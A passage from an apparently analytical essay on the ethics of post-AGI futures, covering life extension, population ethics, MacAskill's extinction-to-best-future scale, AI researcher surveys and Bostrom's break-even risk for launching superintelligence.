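For a fixed number of people, the sum and the average give the same ranking. The three middle rows are versions of *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's welfare, then adds up the results. With the square root, an extra year for the untreated person counts about six times as much as one for any of the others. With the logarithm it counts 35 times as much, and with the reciprocal (strictly, −1 divided by welfare) more than 1,200 times (own arithmetic).

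The last row is *maximin*, which ranks societies by their worst-off member. On this rule the divided society is no better than one where everybody has 40 years, even though most people in it have 1,360 years more and nobody has fewer. Maximin is too blunt to be the whole assessment. A fixed minimum works better as a separate test, but the result depends on the level chosen. Everyone passes if the minimum is 30 more years, but one person in ten fails if it is 60.

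Prioritarians need not withhold the treatment until everyone can have it, because a gain to someone better off still counts. But they may accept a much lower average in exchange for equality. With the reciprocal, giving everyone 320 years would be better than the divided society.

The real division could be much worse than one in ten. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer notes in *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (The Moscow Times, 2012) that people in rich countries already live about 30 years longer than those in the poorest. If only the rich could slow ageing, the poor majority might die when the rich were a tenth of the way through their lives. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of anti-ageing research, replies that the price would fall, as it did for computers and AIDS drugs. That is plausible, but people who died before the price fell would not benefit.

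### Longer lives or more lives

The sum and the average can rank outcomes differently when the number of people changes. Suppose the world can hold ten billion people at a time. It then has room for 125 million births a year if everyone lives 80 years, but only about 7 million if everyone lives 1,400 years. Over 1,400 years, 175 billion people would be born with the shorter lifespan and ten billion with the longer one, but both worlds would contain 14 trillion years of life (own arithmetic).

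*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) compares rules on a simpler case. Either five billion people live for 100 years and then another five billion do the same, or the first five billion live for 200 years. If every year is equally good, total welfare is the same, so the two outcomes are equally good on the total view. Average welfare per person is higher with the longer lives. But averaging has the strange consequence that adding people with very bad lives can improve a population if everyone else's life is even worse.

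*Critical-level utilitarianism*, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, also favours longer lives. It subtracts a fixed amount k from each person's lifetime welfare before adding the results together, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds k. In Arrhenius's case, replacement involves twice as many people, so the total subtracted is twice as large.

To match common intuitions, k has to be very high. Arrhenius imagines a couple whose child will live 80 very good years if they have no more children. If they have a second, that child will live 80 very good years but the first will live only 41. Even if k is 40 very good years, having the second child comes out better under the theory, by 41 to 40. But a higher k makes another problem worse. If k is 100, adding 100 people with a lifetime welfare of 90 each lowers the total by 1,000, while adding five people whose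 lives are worse than nothing, at −50 each, lowers it by only 750 (own arithmetic). Adding the five miserable people is then the better option under the theory, which Arrhenius takes as a decisive reason to reject it.

Some philosophers think a steady supply of new people matters in itself. Temkin (2008) concludes in *Is living longer living better?* that we should favour ongoing reproduction over immortality. Counting life years would not capture whatever is lost when children become rare.

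### Singer's longevity pill

In 1991 Singer argued against developing a drug that would double the human lifespan, although he agreed that the people who took it would have better lives. Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* sets out the numbers. The pill raises life expectancy from 75 years to 150. During the extra years, people stay about as healthy as a 60-year-old, and their happiness is 4 out of 10 instead of 5. Because resources are limited, only half as many people can be born. Over the same long period, the totals are:

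- without the pill: 2 billion people × 75 years × 5 = 750 billion
- with the pill: 1 billion people × 150 years × 4.5 = 675 billion

A person who takes the pill gets 675 units of happiness over her life, compared with 375 for someone in the world without it. But total happiness is 10% lower in the world with the pill, so Singer concluded that the research should not go ahead.

The same number of people are alive at any time in both worlds, so the totals differ only because Singer assumes that years after 75 are less happy. If those years were just as happy, the totals would be equal, and if they averaged 5.5, the pill would raise the total by 5% (own arithmetic). Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, argues that people's later years are on average their happiest, and that happier people would be more likely to choose the treatment. Treatments that restored youthful health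 would further weaken Singer's assumption, though the boredom that Bernard Williams predicted would support it.

Longer lives also reduce the share of the population who are children. In a stable population, a quarter of people are under 20 if everyone lives 80 years, compared with 1.4% if everyone lives 1,400 years (own arithmetic). If adult years are better than childhood ones, this favours longer lives.

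The philosopher Russell Blackford accepts Singer's numbers but rejects his test. In a summary for IEET (2009), he holds that we should choose the more benevolent policy, the one under which the people who come to exist have the most fortunate lives. In his example, described in Reason, a god can create either one billion people with a happiness of 6 or six billion with a happiness of 1.5. The larger world has the greater total happiness, nine billion against six billion, but Blackford thinks a benevolent god would create the smaller one.

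Many people would agree about that pair of worlds. But if only the quality of lives mattered, a world with one person at 6.1 would be better than a world with a billion people at 6. Blackford therefore needs some account of how numbers matter, and an appeal to benevolence doesn't provide one.

Singer was much more supportive of anti-ageing research in his 2012 column. He suggested that it might be better to have fewer people living longer, because only those who are born know what death deprives them of. He also thought that even if de Grey had only a small chance of being right, the possible benefit was large enough to make the research more worth funding than areas of medicine that receive more money.

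John Davis, another philosopher, asks what should happen if people want both long lives and children. In his example, also from Reason, 31 people in 100 would do both if the law allowed it. If the law made everyone choose, 19 would rather have the treatment and 50 would rather have children. Davis weights each group by the years at stake, 500 for each person who wants treatment and 100 for each who doesn't. Letting people do both wins by 15,500 years to 14,500, even if it leads to overcrowding. But he guessed the group sizes, and moving three people from the first group to the last would reverse the result (own arithmetic).

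### Ten lives of 70 years or one of 700

In *How much life does a man need?*, the physician Gregory Lewis makes a more radical case against life extension, one that does not depend on later years being worse. The universe can support only a finite amount of life, so a longer life for one person leaves less for others. If a benefit matters more when its recipient has had less, as prioritarians hold, it is better to give ten people 70 years each than to give one person 700. If the value of a life is the square root of its length, for example, the ten lives together are worth about three times as much as the single one (own arithmetic).

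Lewis also imagines ten possible people who don't know which of them will exist. They can choose a rule under which each lives for 70 years, or one under which one of them lives for 700 years and the others never exist. He thinks they would choose the certainty of 70 years.

One objection is that the same reasoning favours two lives of 40 years over one of 80, and eventually billions of lives lasting microseconds. Lewis replies that the early years are largely preparation for adulthood, so very short lives would waste most of the available time. He still suspects that the ideal lifespan is under 70 years, and raises the possibility of public spending to promote smoking, alcohol and fatty food.

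His ideal length depends heavily on how strong the priority is. Suppose the first 20 years of life add nothing and every later year adds the same amount. The best lifespan is then 40 years with the square root (an exponent of 0.5) and 200 years with an exponent of 0.9, and with no priority at all there is no upper limit (own arithmetic). The square-root version implies that the medicine and sanitation that raised life expectancy from 40 to 80 made the world worse if they left room for fewer people. That is a good reason to distrust applying such strong priority to people who might never exist.

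Singer's and Lewis's arguments also hold only if there is no room for more people. Reason points out that the countries with the longest lives already have too few births to replace their populations. As long as the population is shrinking, a person who lives longer takes up a place that nobody else would have filled.

### The person-affecting reply

On the person-affecting view, nobody loses anything by never being born. Broome, whom Arrhenius quotes, explains that it can't be worse for someone never to have lived, because there would be nobody for it to be worse for. But people who already exist would lose centuries of life without life-extension treatment. Lewis accepts that life extension seems "a very good thing" if only the welfare of existing people counts.

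The difficulty is to state the view without contradictions. Consider three possible worlds:

- Ann has a welfare of 2 and Ben has 1.
- Ben has 2 and Cara has 1.
- Cara has 2 and Ann has 1.

If only people who exist in both of the worlds being compared matter, the world with Ben and Cara is better than the world with Ann and Ben, because Ben is better off in it. The world with Cara and Ann is better than the world with Ben and Cara, because Cara is better off in it. But Ann is better off with Ben than with Cara, so the world with Ann and Ben is better than the world with Cara and Ann, and the ranking is circular. Lewis shows that a series of such choices can lead to a world that is much worse for everyone in it.

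Arrhenius discusses a version that avoids the circularity by adding up everyone's welfare and subtracting a penalty whenever someone is worse off than she could have been. In his simple case, life extension comes out better because people who live for 100 years when they could have had 200 have a complaint, while people who are never born have none.

Lewis has a counterexample to this version as well. Suppose one person can live alone with a welfare of 10, or have 11 alongside three new people, one of whom gets 10 and the other two 1 each. There are three such options, depending on which newcomer gets the 10. Each has a total welfare of 23, but two newcomers are always 9 points worse off than they could have been, so a penalty of 18 reduces the score to 5. Living alone scores 9, after a penalty of 1 because the person could have had 11. Living alone therefore ranks higher under the theory,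 even though it is worse for the person who already exists and prevents three worthwhile lives.

Arrhenius rejects this theory too. Masny (2025) writes in *Extension and replacement* that a fully compelling justification for preferring longer lives to more lives is still hard to find in the literature, and offers a new one.

None of this undermines the claim that people now alive would benefit enormously. An assessment of the benefit to them can rely on the person-affecting reply. An impersonal assessment should treat longer lives and more lives as roughly equal in value in a full world, and adjust for whether later years would be better or worse than earlier ones.

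### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

Even among people who already exist, only those who live until the transition can benefit from it. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for launching superintelligence early. Old and sick people are less able to wait for a safer launch. Poor or miserable people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it succeeds.

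Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom argues that this doesn't mean they can wait longer for AGI, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their youth. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, though the gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

How much extra weight the old should get depends on what makes a lifespan unlucky. Suppose that, without AGI, a woman of 75 will die at 87 and a man of 25 will die at 90. The table shows how much her interests would count relative to his under each measure of bad luck, if halving the relevant number of years doubled a person's weight (own arithmetic). The last column gives Bostrom's view of how each measure would shift the best launch date.

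| A person is badly off if she has | Her weight relative to his | Launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Few years left | 5.4 | Earlier |
| A short life in total | 1.03 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Lived few years so far | 0.33 | Later |
| Not yet reached about 70 (the "full cup") | Below 1 | Later |

Counting years left and counting total years support the same conclusion here, but to very different degrees. Bostrom expects that in rich countries, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from more decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern.

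Total years gives the intuitive answer in two cases that test the measures. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. Their claims to the drug seem about equal, which counts against using years already lived. In Lewis's case, a fire traps a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. Only one can be saved, and either would live ten more years if rescued. Most people would save the 20-year-old, which counts against using years left.

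On that measure, age alone adds little to the case for an early launch in rich countries. It would add more if ageing treatments were coming in a few decades anyway, because people who died just before then would have lived far shorter lives than everyone else. In the example, if the man could expect to live to 200 without AGI, the woman's weight would rise from 1.03 to 2.3 times his (own arithmetic). The argument from sickness and poverty does not depend on this choice, because people can be badly off at any age.

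Bostrom's weights reflect how people would fare without AGI. A prioritarian could instead base the weights on how people would fare after a launch. A five-year-old who died in a catastrophe would have had one of the shortest lives, so this approach gives extra weight to the harm of a failed launch and favours more caution.

### Rulers and opinions that never die

If people stopped dying of old age, powerful people might keep their positions indefinitely and social attitudes might stop changing. In a stable population, newcomers replace 1.25% of people each year if lives last 80 years, but only 0.07% if they last 1,400 years. A change in attitudes that now takes 40 years through younger generations replacing older ones would take 700 years (own arithmetic).

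Attitudes can change without older generations dying. American opinion on same-sex marriage shifted within about two decades, largely because people of all ages changed their views. Long lives may be a bigger problem for science. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported in 2019 that after eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had never worked with them published more in the dead scientists' fields, and this new work was unusually likely to be highly cited. Universities could create the same opening for outsiders by rotating posts and grants, but they would have to do it deliberately.

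Dictators are a more serious worry. Many lose power to coups, revolts or rivals, and that would still happen in a world without ageing. If every dictator had a 5% chance of falling each year, only about one in 28,500 would last 200 years. But some regimes are much more secure than average. If 2% of dictators had only a 0.1% chance of falling each year, about four-fifths of that group would still be in power after 200 years (own arithmetic). AI could enlarge this group by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs.

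Defenders of long lives reply that reformers would live longer too, and that parties and dynasties already outlast individual rulers. People who expected to live for centuries might also think more carefully about distant consequences. These are reasonable points, but a secure dictator can imprison reformers for centuries, and a ruler's death is sometimes a country's only chance to change course.

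Term limits are a better remedy for entrenched rulers than limits on lifespan, but they have to be in place before a ruler is secure enough to ignore them. If we waited 200 years for politics to mature before ending ageing, about 12 billion people would die at the present death rate (own arithmetic), including nearly everyone now alive. That delay would be justified only if entrenchment were both likely and very hard to prevent in other ways.

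### Animals and digital minds

A transition that goes well for people may not go well for other animals. In a March 2026 post, Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance that it would at about 30%. He counts AGI as going well for people if they end up at least as well off as now. He sets a higher bar for animals, whose good experiences must outweigh the bad, and by more than today. He expects successful AI to adopt roughly the values of present-day humans, who tolerate factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. Cheap cultivated meat might end factory farming anyway, but it would not help wild animals.

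Giving animals even a small weight can noticeably change the total. Suppose ten billion people live 5 points above the neutral level, while 30 billion farmed animals live 3 points below it and each counts a tenth as much as a person. The animals reduce the yearly total from 50 billion points to 41 billion, so ending animal farming would add as much as raising every person's satisfaction by 0.9 points (own arithmetic). Wild animals are so numerous that they could easily determine whether the total is positive, but nobody knows whether their lives are good on balance.

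Digital minds could matter even more, because people could copy them and run them in very large numbers. A trillion conscious digital minds would outnumber ten billion humans by 100 to one, and if each counted as much as a person, their welfare would largely determine both the sum and the average. On the person-affecting view, minds that exist only because of the transition would not count when deciding whether to bring it about, but once they existed, mistreating them would harm them as it would anyone else.

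## Placing whole futures on a scale from extinction to the best attainable

Adding up welfare can show which of two futures is better, but not how close either comes to the best that people could have reached. Measuring that requires a scale with a fixed bottom and top. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, sets out the most detailed one.

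### Extinction at 0, the best feasible future at 1

MacAskill puts extinction at 0, meaning that humanity dies out and nothing of moral value takes its place. He puts the *best feasible future* at 1, meaning a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An unreachable perfect world would be a poor choice for 1, because every achievable future might then score close to 0. Futures worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering, have negative scores.

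Scores between 0 and 1 come from comparing a guaranteed future with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A future scores 0.3 if it would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. MacAskill calls a future above 0.5 *mostly great* and one above 0.9 a *eutopia*.

A score of 50% therefore means that a future is as good as a gamble with equal chances of extinction and the best feasible future, not that people are half as happy as they could be. If a world of ten billion healthy, free and happy people scores 30%, then a gamble with a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction is better than having that world for certain. Someone could accept this and still refuse the gamble because they think it is wrong to risk other people's lives.

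The method also requires complete and consistent rankings. Someone who thinks a free but unhappy world can't be compared with a happy but unfree one won't be able to score both.

### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities, *Surviving* and *Flourishing*. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Flourishing* is the average score of the future if such a loss is avoided.

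He thinks survival is more than 80% likely but that flourishing is below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future has an expected value of 0.08. Compare two improvements of ten percentage points (own arithmetic):

- Raising survival to 90% gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a gain of 0.01.
- Raising flourishing to 20% gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a gain of 0.08.

Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.02, while perfecting every future in which humanity survives would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as guaranteeing survival.

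These results depend on flourishing starting so low. If it were 90%, ten more points of survival would add 0.09 and ten more points of flourishing only 0.08 (own arithmetic). Ten points of one may also be harder to gain than ten points of the other. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view, since it is unclear what anyone can do now to improve the distant future. He therefore claims only that flourishing is roughly as high a priority as survival.

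### Moral catastrophes that people live with

The main argument for a low score is that a society can go badly wrong without its members noticing. For most of the time since farming began, most people lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments. People adopted these practices because of moral beliefs that even some of the victims shared, not because poverty forced them to.

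MacAskill and Moorhouse think the present also contains a moral disaster. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. Other moral views identify different disasters. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions each year. Cosmopolitans, who give equal weight to people everywhere, point to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases, and many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith.

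These views contradict one another, but if any of them is right, the world has lost much of its potential value in a way that many people don't recognise. This is good evidence that serious moral errors are common. It is weaker evidence about a very rich future, because abundance might remove some of those errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this with the example of someone who has chronic pain but is otherwise satisfied with life. That person's life may be far from ideal today but close to ideal as soon as somebody finds a cure.

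### Why a common-sense utopia might score close to 0

To test whether abundance would be enough, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

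This is better than most of what the heads of AI companies promise, but it could miss most of what is attainable. The most obvious reason is that it could be too small. The part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies. If twice as many good lives are twice as good, even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth. A utopia confined to one solar system would score far less.

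Size is only one of the possible errors. Several others would leave the inhabitants perfectly content:

- **Digital minds:** People might own them and treat them much worse than they could. Giving them full voting rights could be a mistake too, because they might soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values matter in particular.
- **Welfare:** People might fill the future with machines that feel bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. If only experience matters, the opposite choice, of rich and varied human lives, would waste most of the available resources.
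- **Space:** Whoever reached other star systems first might keep them for good. Equal shares for everyone alive could also go badly if some people wasted theirs or used them to do harm.
- **Reflection:** The first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking them through.

In most of these cases, every choice would be a serious error on some reasonable moral view. This suggests that a future could easily contain a serious error, but it doesn't show that each error would remove nearly all of the future's value. How much value a single error removes depends on how the different parts of a good future combine.

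### Multiplying the factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A low score on any one factor would then make the whole future's value low. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

A society could do well on every separate factor and still fall short of a mostly great future. Multiplying ten factors at 90% each gives a future worth 35% of the best attainable (0.9^10), and multiplying ten at 80% each gives one worth 11% (0.8^10, own arithmetic).

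In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, so the average future is about a fifteenth as good (own arithmetic).

The model treats the factors as independent, which lowers the result, although wise institutions would probably improve several at once. If all five factors always had the same value, the average would be 1/6, or 17%, instead of 3%. Adding factors also lowers the result. Five factors at 90% give 59%, while 20 at 90% give 12%, so an assessor could lower a future's score merely by dividing "freedom" into freedom of speech and freedom of movement and giving each 90% (own arithmetic).

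The Human Development Index also multiplies its scores, but it then takes a root so that small shortfalls don't compound. Ten factors at 90% would give 90% by that method (own arithmetic). A very low score on one factor still pulls the result down sharply, and a single zero brings it to zero. Using the plain product requires a further reason to think that small shortfalls compound, and the evidence for that is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone with severe depression may be much worse off than their health, money and friendships would suggest. That is true, but it doesn't show that ten minor problems would spoil a life as one severe problem can.

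### Which moral views make the top hard to reach

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view *fussy* if few of the likely futures come close to the best one, and *easygoing* if many do. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Their argument depends on whether value is *bounded*, meaning that there is a limit to how good a world can be, however large it is.

If value is unbounded and grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use most of the accessible universe, and use it in nearly the best way, because some uses are probably far better than others. In one small survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds designed to have good experiences might have much better ones than any human. This is speculative, but it would mean that even a universe full of happy people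 could be well below the best attainable future.

A bounded view is easygoing only if its limit applies to the value of the difference that humanity makes. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens out is nearly straight, so twice as many good lives are still almost exactly twice as good.

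It also has to combine good and bad things in the right way. Suppose a future with as much good as n common-sense utopias has a value of n/(n + 0.25). One common-sense utopia is then worth 0.8, ten are worth 0.98, and no amount of good is worth more than 1 (own arithmetic).

Suppose a civilisation covers all 10^22 stars within reach, with terrible suffering around just one of them. If the formula applies to good and bad separately, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad subtracts 0.8, leaving 0.2 (own arithmetic). On this view, even a tiny share of suffering can remove most of a future's value, so a near-best future is again hard to reach.

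If the bad is subtracted from the good first, the suffering around one star hardly matters. But on this version, a future with a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough happiness to balance it is worth 0, and adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise it to 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this kind of view is easygoing, but find it implausible, partly because of this strange result.

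### The case that a good future is already near the top

Many people would still put a common-sense utopia at 0.8 or higher, and they have good reasons. The best is that linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources, imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If the utopia has one part in 10^22 of the value of the best attainable future, the gamble is about 10^17 times as good (own arithmetic). MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that linear views can seem fanatical, and that on their definition of value it is not obvious that most futures fall far short of the best.

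A second reason is that people in a common-sense utopia would gain little from more resources. They already have long lives, freedom and more than they need, and the value of extra consumption falls steeply as people get richer. Filling another galaxy would create new people without making anyone already alive better off. On the person-affecting view, creating new people does not count in a future's favor, so most of the gap between a common-sense utopia and the best attainable future disappears.

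The list of possible errors is also less damaging than it looks, because someone who cares mainly that people can live as they choose doesn't have to accept that a future fails for having too few people or bliss machines. On this view, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call *easygoing liberalism*, a free society that satisfies many conceptions of a good life reasonably well is better than one that commits entirely to a single theory.

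Their objection to limiting only the difference that humanity makes can be answered in a similar way. A parent doesn't care less about her child's welfare when she learns that there are billions of other children. Likewise, people might care how well humanity does without first finding out how many other civilisations exist. That attitude leads to some inconsistent rankings of gambles, but many ordinary loyalties do too.

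MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a near-best world may only seem to be within reach. People often think their life would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, then want something else once they get it. If each improvement revealed that further improvements were possible, people would learn that they had set the top of the scale too low. But the same habit makes people undervalue what they already have, so dissatisfaction in a wonderful world would be poor evidence that it was far from the top.

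Even if the top of the scale is a narrow target, people may still reach it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. People with different values could also trade, so that those who care about the Earth keep it as they like and those who care about size use distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will reach the target by default, but they don't think a narrow target is necessarily an unlikely one.

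The case for a high score is strongest when the score measures how good life would be for people now alive. On an impersonal view, the case depends on the substantial assumption that value levels off early. It also applies only to futures that fully meet the description of a common-sense utopia, which excludes a rich world that kept factory farms or mistreated digital minds.

### Why one average score can mislead

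An assessor who is unsure which view is right might average the scores from each view. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this using example numbers, with three views and equal confidence in each.

| Future | Value unbounded | Value bounded in both directions | Good bounded, bad unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
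| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The common-sense utopia gets an average of 0.53, although none of the three views gives it a score anywhere near that.

The average is even less reliable when a future could be worse than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, 5% of a eutopia and 5% of extinction. The ambitious plan gives a 70% chance of a eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If a eutopia counts as 1 and a dystopia as the worst feasible future, the cautious plan averages 0.53 and the ambitious one −333. Without the third view, the ambitious plan has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.41 (own arithmetic).

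Part of the trouble comes from setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for every view, which assumes that the distance between those two points matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. An assessor using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight in decisions about benefits of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse try other ways of comparing the views. One makes the two plans almost equally good, and another makes the ambitious plan far better.

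Reporting a separate score for each view is therefore safer. "0.8 if value levels off early, and close to 0 if it grows with resources" is more informative than a single score of 0.53, and readers can see which assumption they would have to reject.

### Judging a future without knowing the top

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people agree more readily about disasters than about flourishing. The bottom of the scale is therefore much better defined than the top. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would be like. He suggests aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a state would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, careful collective decisions and many options still open.

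An assessor could check for these conditions without settling what is ultimately good. For example, two societies might be equally rich and happy, but only one might let a later generation change how it treats digital minds. That society has better prospects on any view that expects people to learn from their mistakes. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out two weaknesses of this approach: the institutions that keep options open could themselves become permanent, and waiting is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the meantime.

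### Scales in words

Some researchers use verbal categories instead of numbers. In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed seven, ranked from best to worst: strong utopia, weak utopia, "pretty good", "conscious meh", "unconscious meh", weak dystopia and strong dystopia. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as one that uses the universe's resources to support lives like those of fairly happy people today. A common-sense utopia in one solar system would presumably rank below that because it is so small, even though its inhabitants would be much happier.

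Surveys of experts usually offer five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". These labels look similar to those on the ladder but have different reference points.

| Scale | Top | Middle or zero | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Best feasible future | Extinction | Futures worse than extinction |
| Soares and Bensinger | At least 95% of potential value | An empty universe, just above the dystopias | Strong dystopia |
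| Expert surveys | "Extremely good" | AI has a roughly neutral effect | "Extremely bad", including extinction |

The surveys ask about the effect of AI, so their middle category is close to the baseline, the world without AGI. Extinction belongs in the bottom category, along with futures full of suffering that would be far worse. A common-sense utopia would surely count as "extremely good", even for a respondent whose moral view implies that it has almost no value on MacAskill's scale.

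### What AI researchers expect

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey using these categories, asked four groups of experts about the long-run effect of machines as capable as people. On average, they gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome, 28% to one that was good on balance, 17% to a neutral one and 13% to a bad one, leaving about 18% for an extremely bad one. The two more theoretical groups put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 19% and 23%, compared with 6% and 8% for the two technical groups (own arithmetic).

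AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%. Those figures imply about an 82% to 90% chance of surviving AI (own arithmetic), close to the 80% in MacAskill's example.

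The estimates are rough. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies. Answers also depend on wording. In the same survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 but to fully automate every occupation only by 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to join an earlier round because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people worried about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, because surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

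Opinion was also divided in a smaller poll of 103 researchers, which Cybernews conducted in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a very or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

None of these surveys measures flourishing in MacAskill's sense. The 24% chance of an "extremely good" future in Müller and Bostrom's survey adds 0.22 to the expected value of the future if such a future is worth 0.9, but only 0.0024 if it is worth 0.01 (own arithmetic). Researchers could narrow this gap by describing a common-sense utopia and asking respondents what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be equally good. They should also ask whether respondents would take that gamble, to separate their view of the outcome from their reluctance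 to risk other people's lives.

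## How much risk the benefits would justify

Imagining a gamble between extinction and a wonderful future is one way to judge how good that future is and how much danger people now alive should accept for longer and richer lives. The *break-even risk* is the probability of catastrophe at which gambling on AGI is as good as declining the gamble. Estimates range from about 2% to 97%, depending mostly on whether success brings only wealth or also centuries of life.

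### Deriving the break-even risk

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A launch kills everyone at once with probability p, and otherwise succeeds. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ without AGI and m₁ after a successful launch, and the quality of a year of life is q₀ without it and q₁ after it. Since a life with a constant hazard m lasts 1/m years on average, the two options are worth:

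- never launching: q₀/m₀
- launching: (1 − p) × q₁/m₁

Developing AGI and forgoing it give the same expected quality-adjusted years of life when p = 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). Here p is the probability that the transition is fatal, q is quality of life and m is the annual death rate, with subscript 0 for life without AGI and 1 for life after a successful transition. If people have 40 years left without AGI and 1,400 after a successful transition, and quality of life doesn't change, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

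Doubling the quality of life after AGI raises the break-even risk only to 98.6%, because the extra years already make the benefit so large. Quality matters more if AGI adds few years. If people got 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good (own arithmetic).

More generally, if success makes a person's remaining life M times as good, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/M. This formula converts the multiples from earlier sections into break-even risks (own arithmetic).

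| How the years count | Multiple | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 35 | 97% |
| With a curvature of 0.26 | 14 | 93% |
| A tenth as much after age seventy | 4.4 | 77% |
| Half as much with each century ahead | 3.7 | 73% |
| Discounted at 3% | 1.8 | 44% |
| Discounted at 3%, then a curvature of 0.26 | 1.54 | 35% |

These figures treat every failure as a quick death. Suppose that in one failure out of ten, people instead lived for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as the successful future is good. The highest justifiable risk of failure would then fall from 97% to 88%, or to 65% if half of all failures were like that (own arithmetic).

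### If waiting makes a launch safer

A launch can usually be delayed instead of abandoned, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Suppose an immediate launch would kill everyone with probability p₀, and each year of research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105.

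The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as much as it saved. Once the risk has fallen to p, a further year has three effects:

- It lowers the risk by about rp, which saves that share of the long lives.
- It lets people live through the year itself, which is worth a share m₁ of a 1,400-year life.
- A share m₀ of people die, each of whom would have had a 1 − p chance of a long life.

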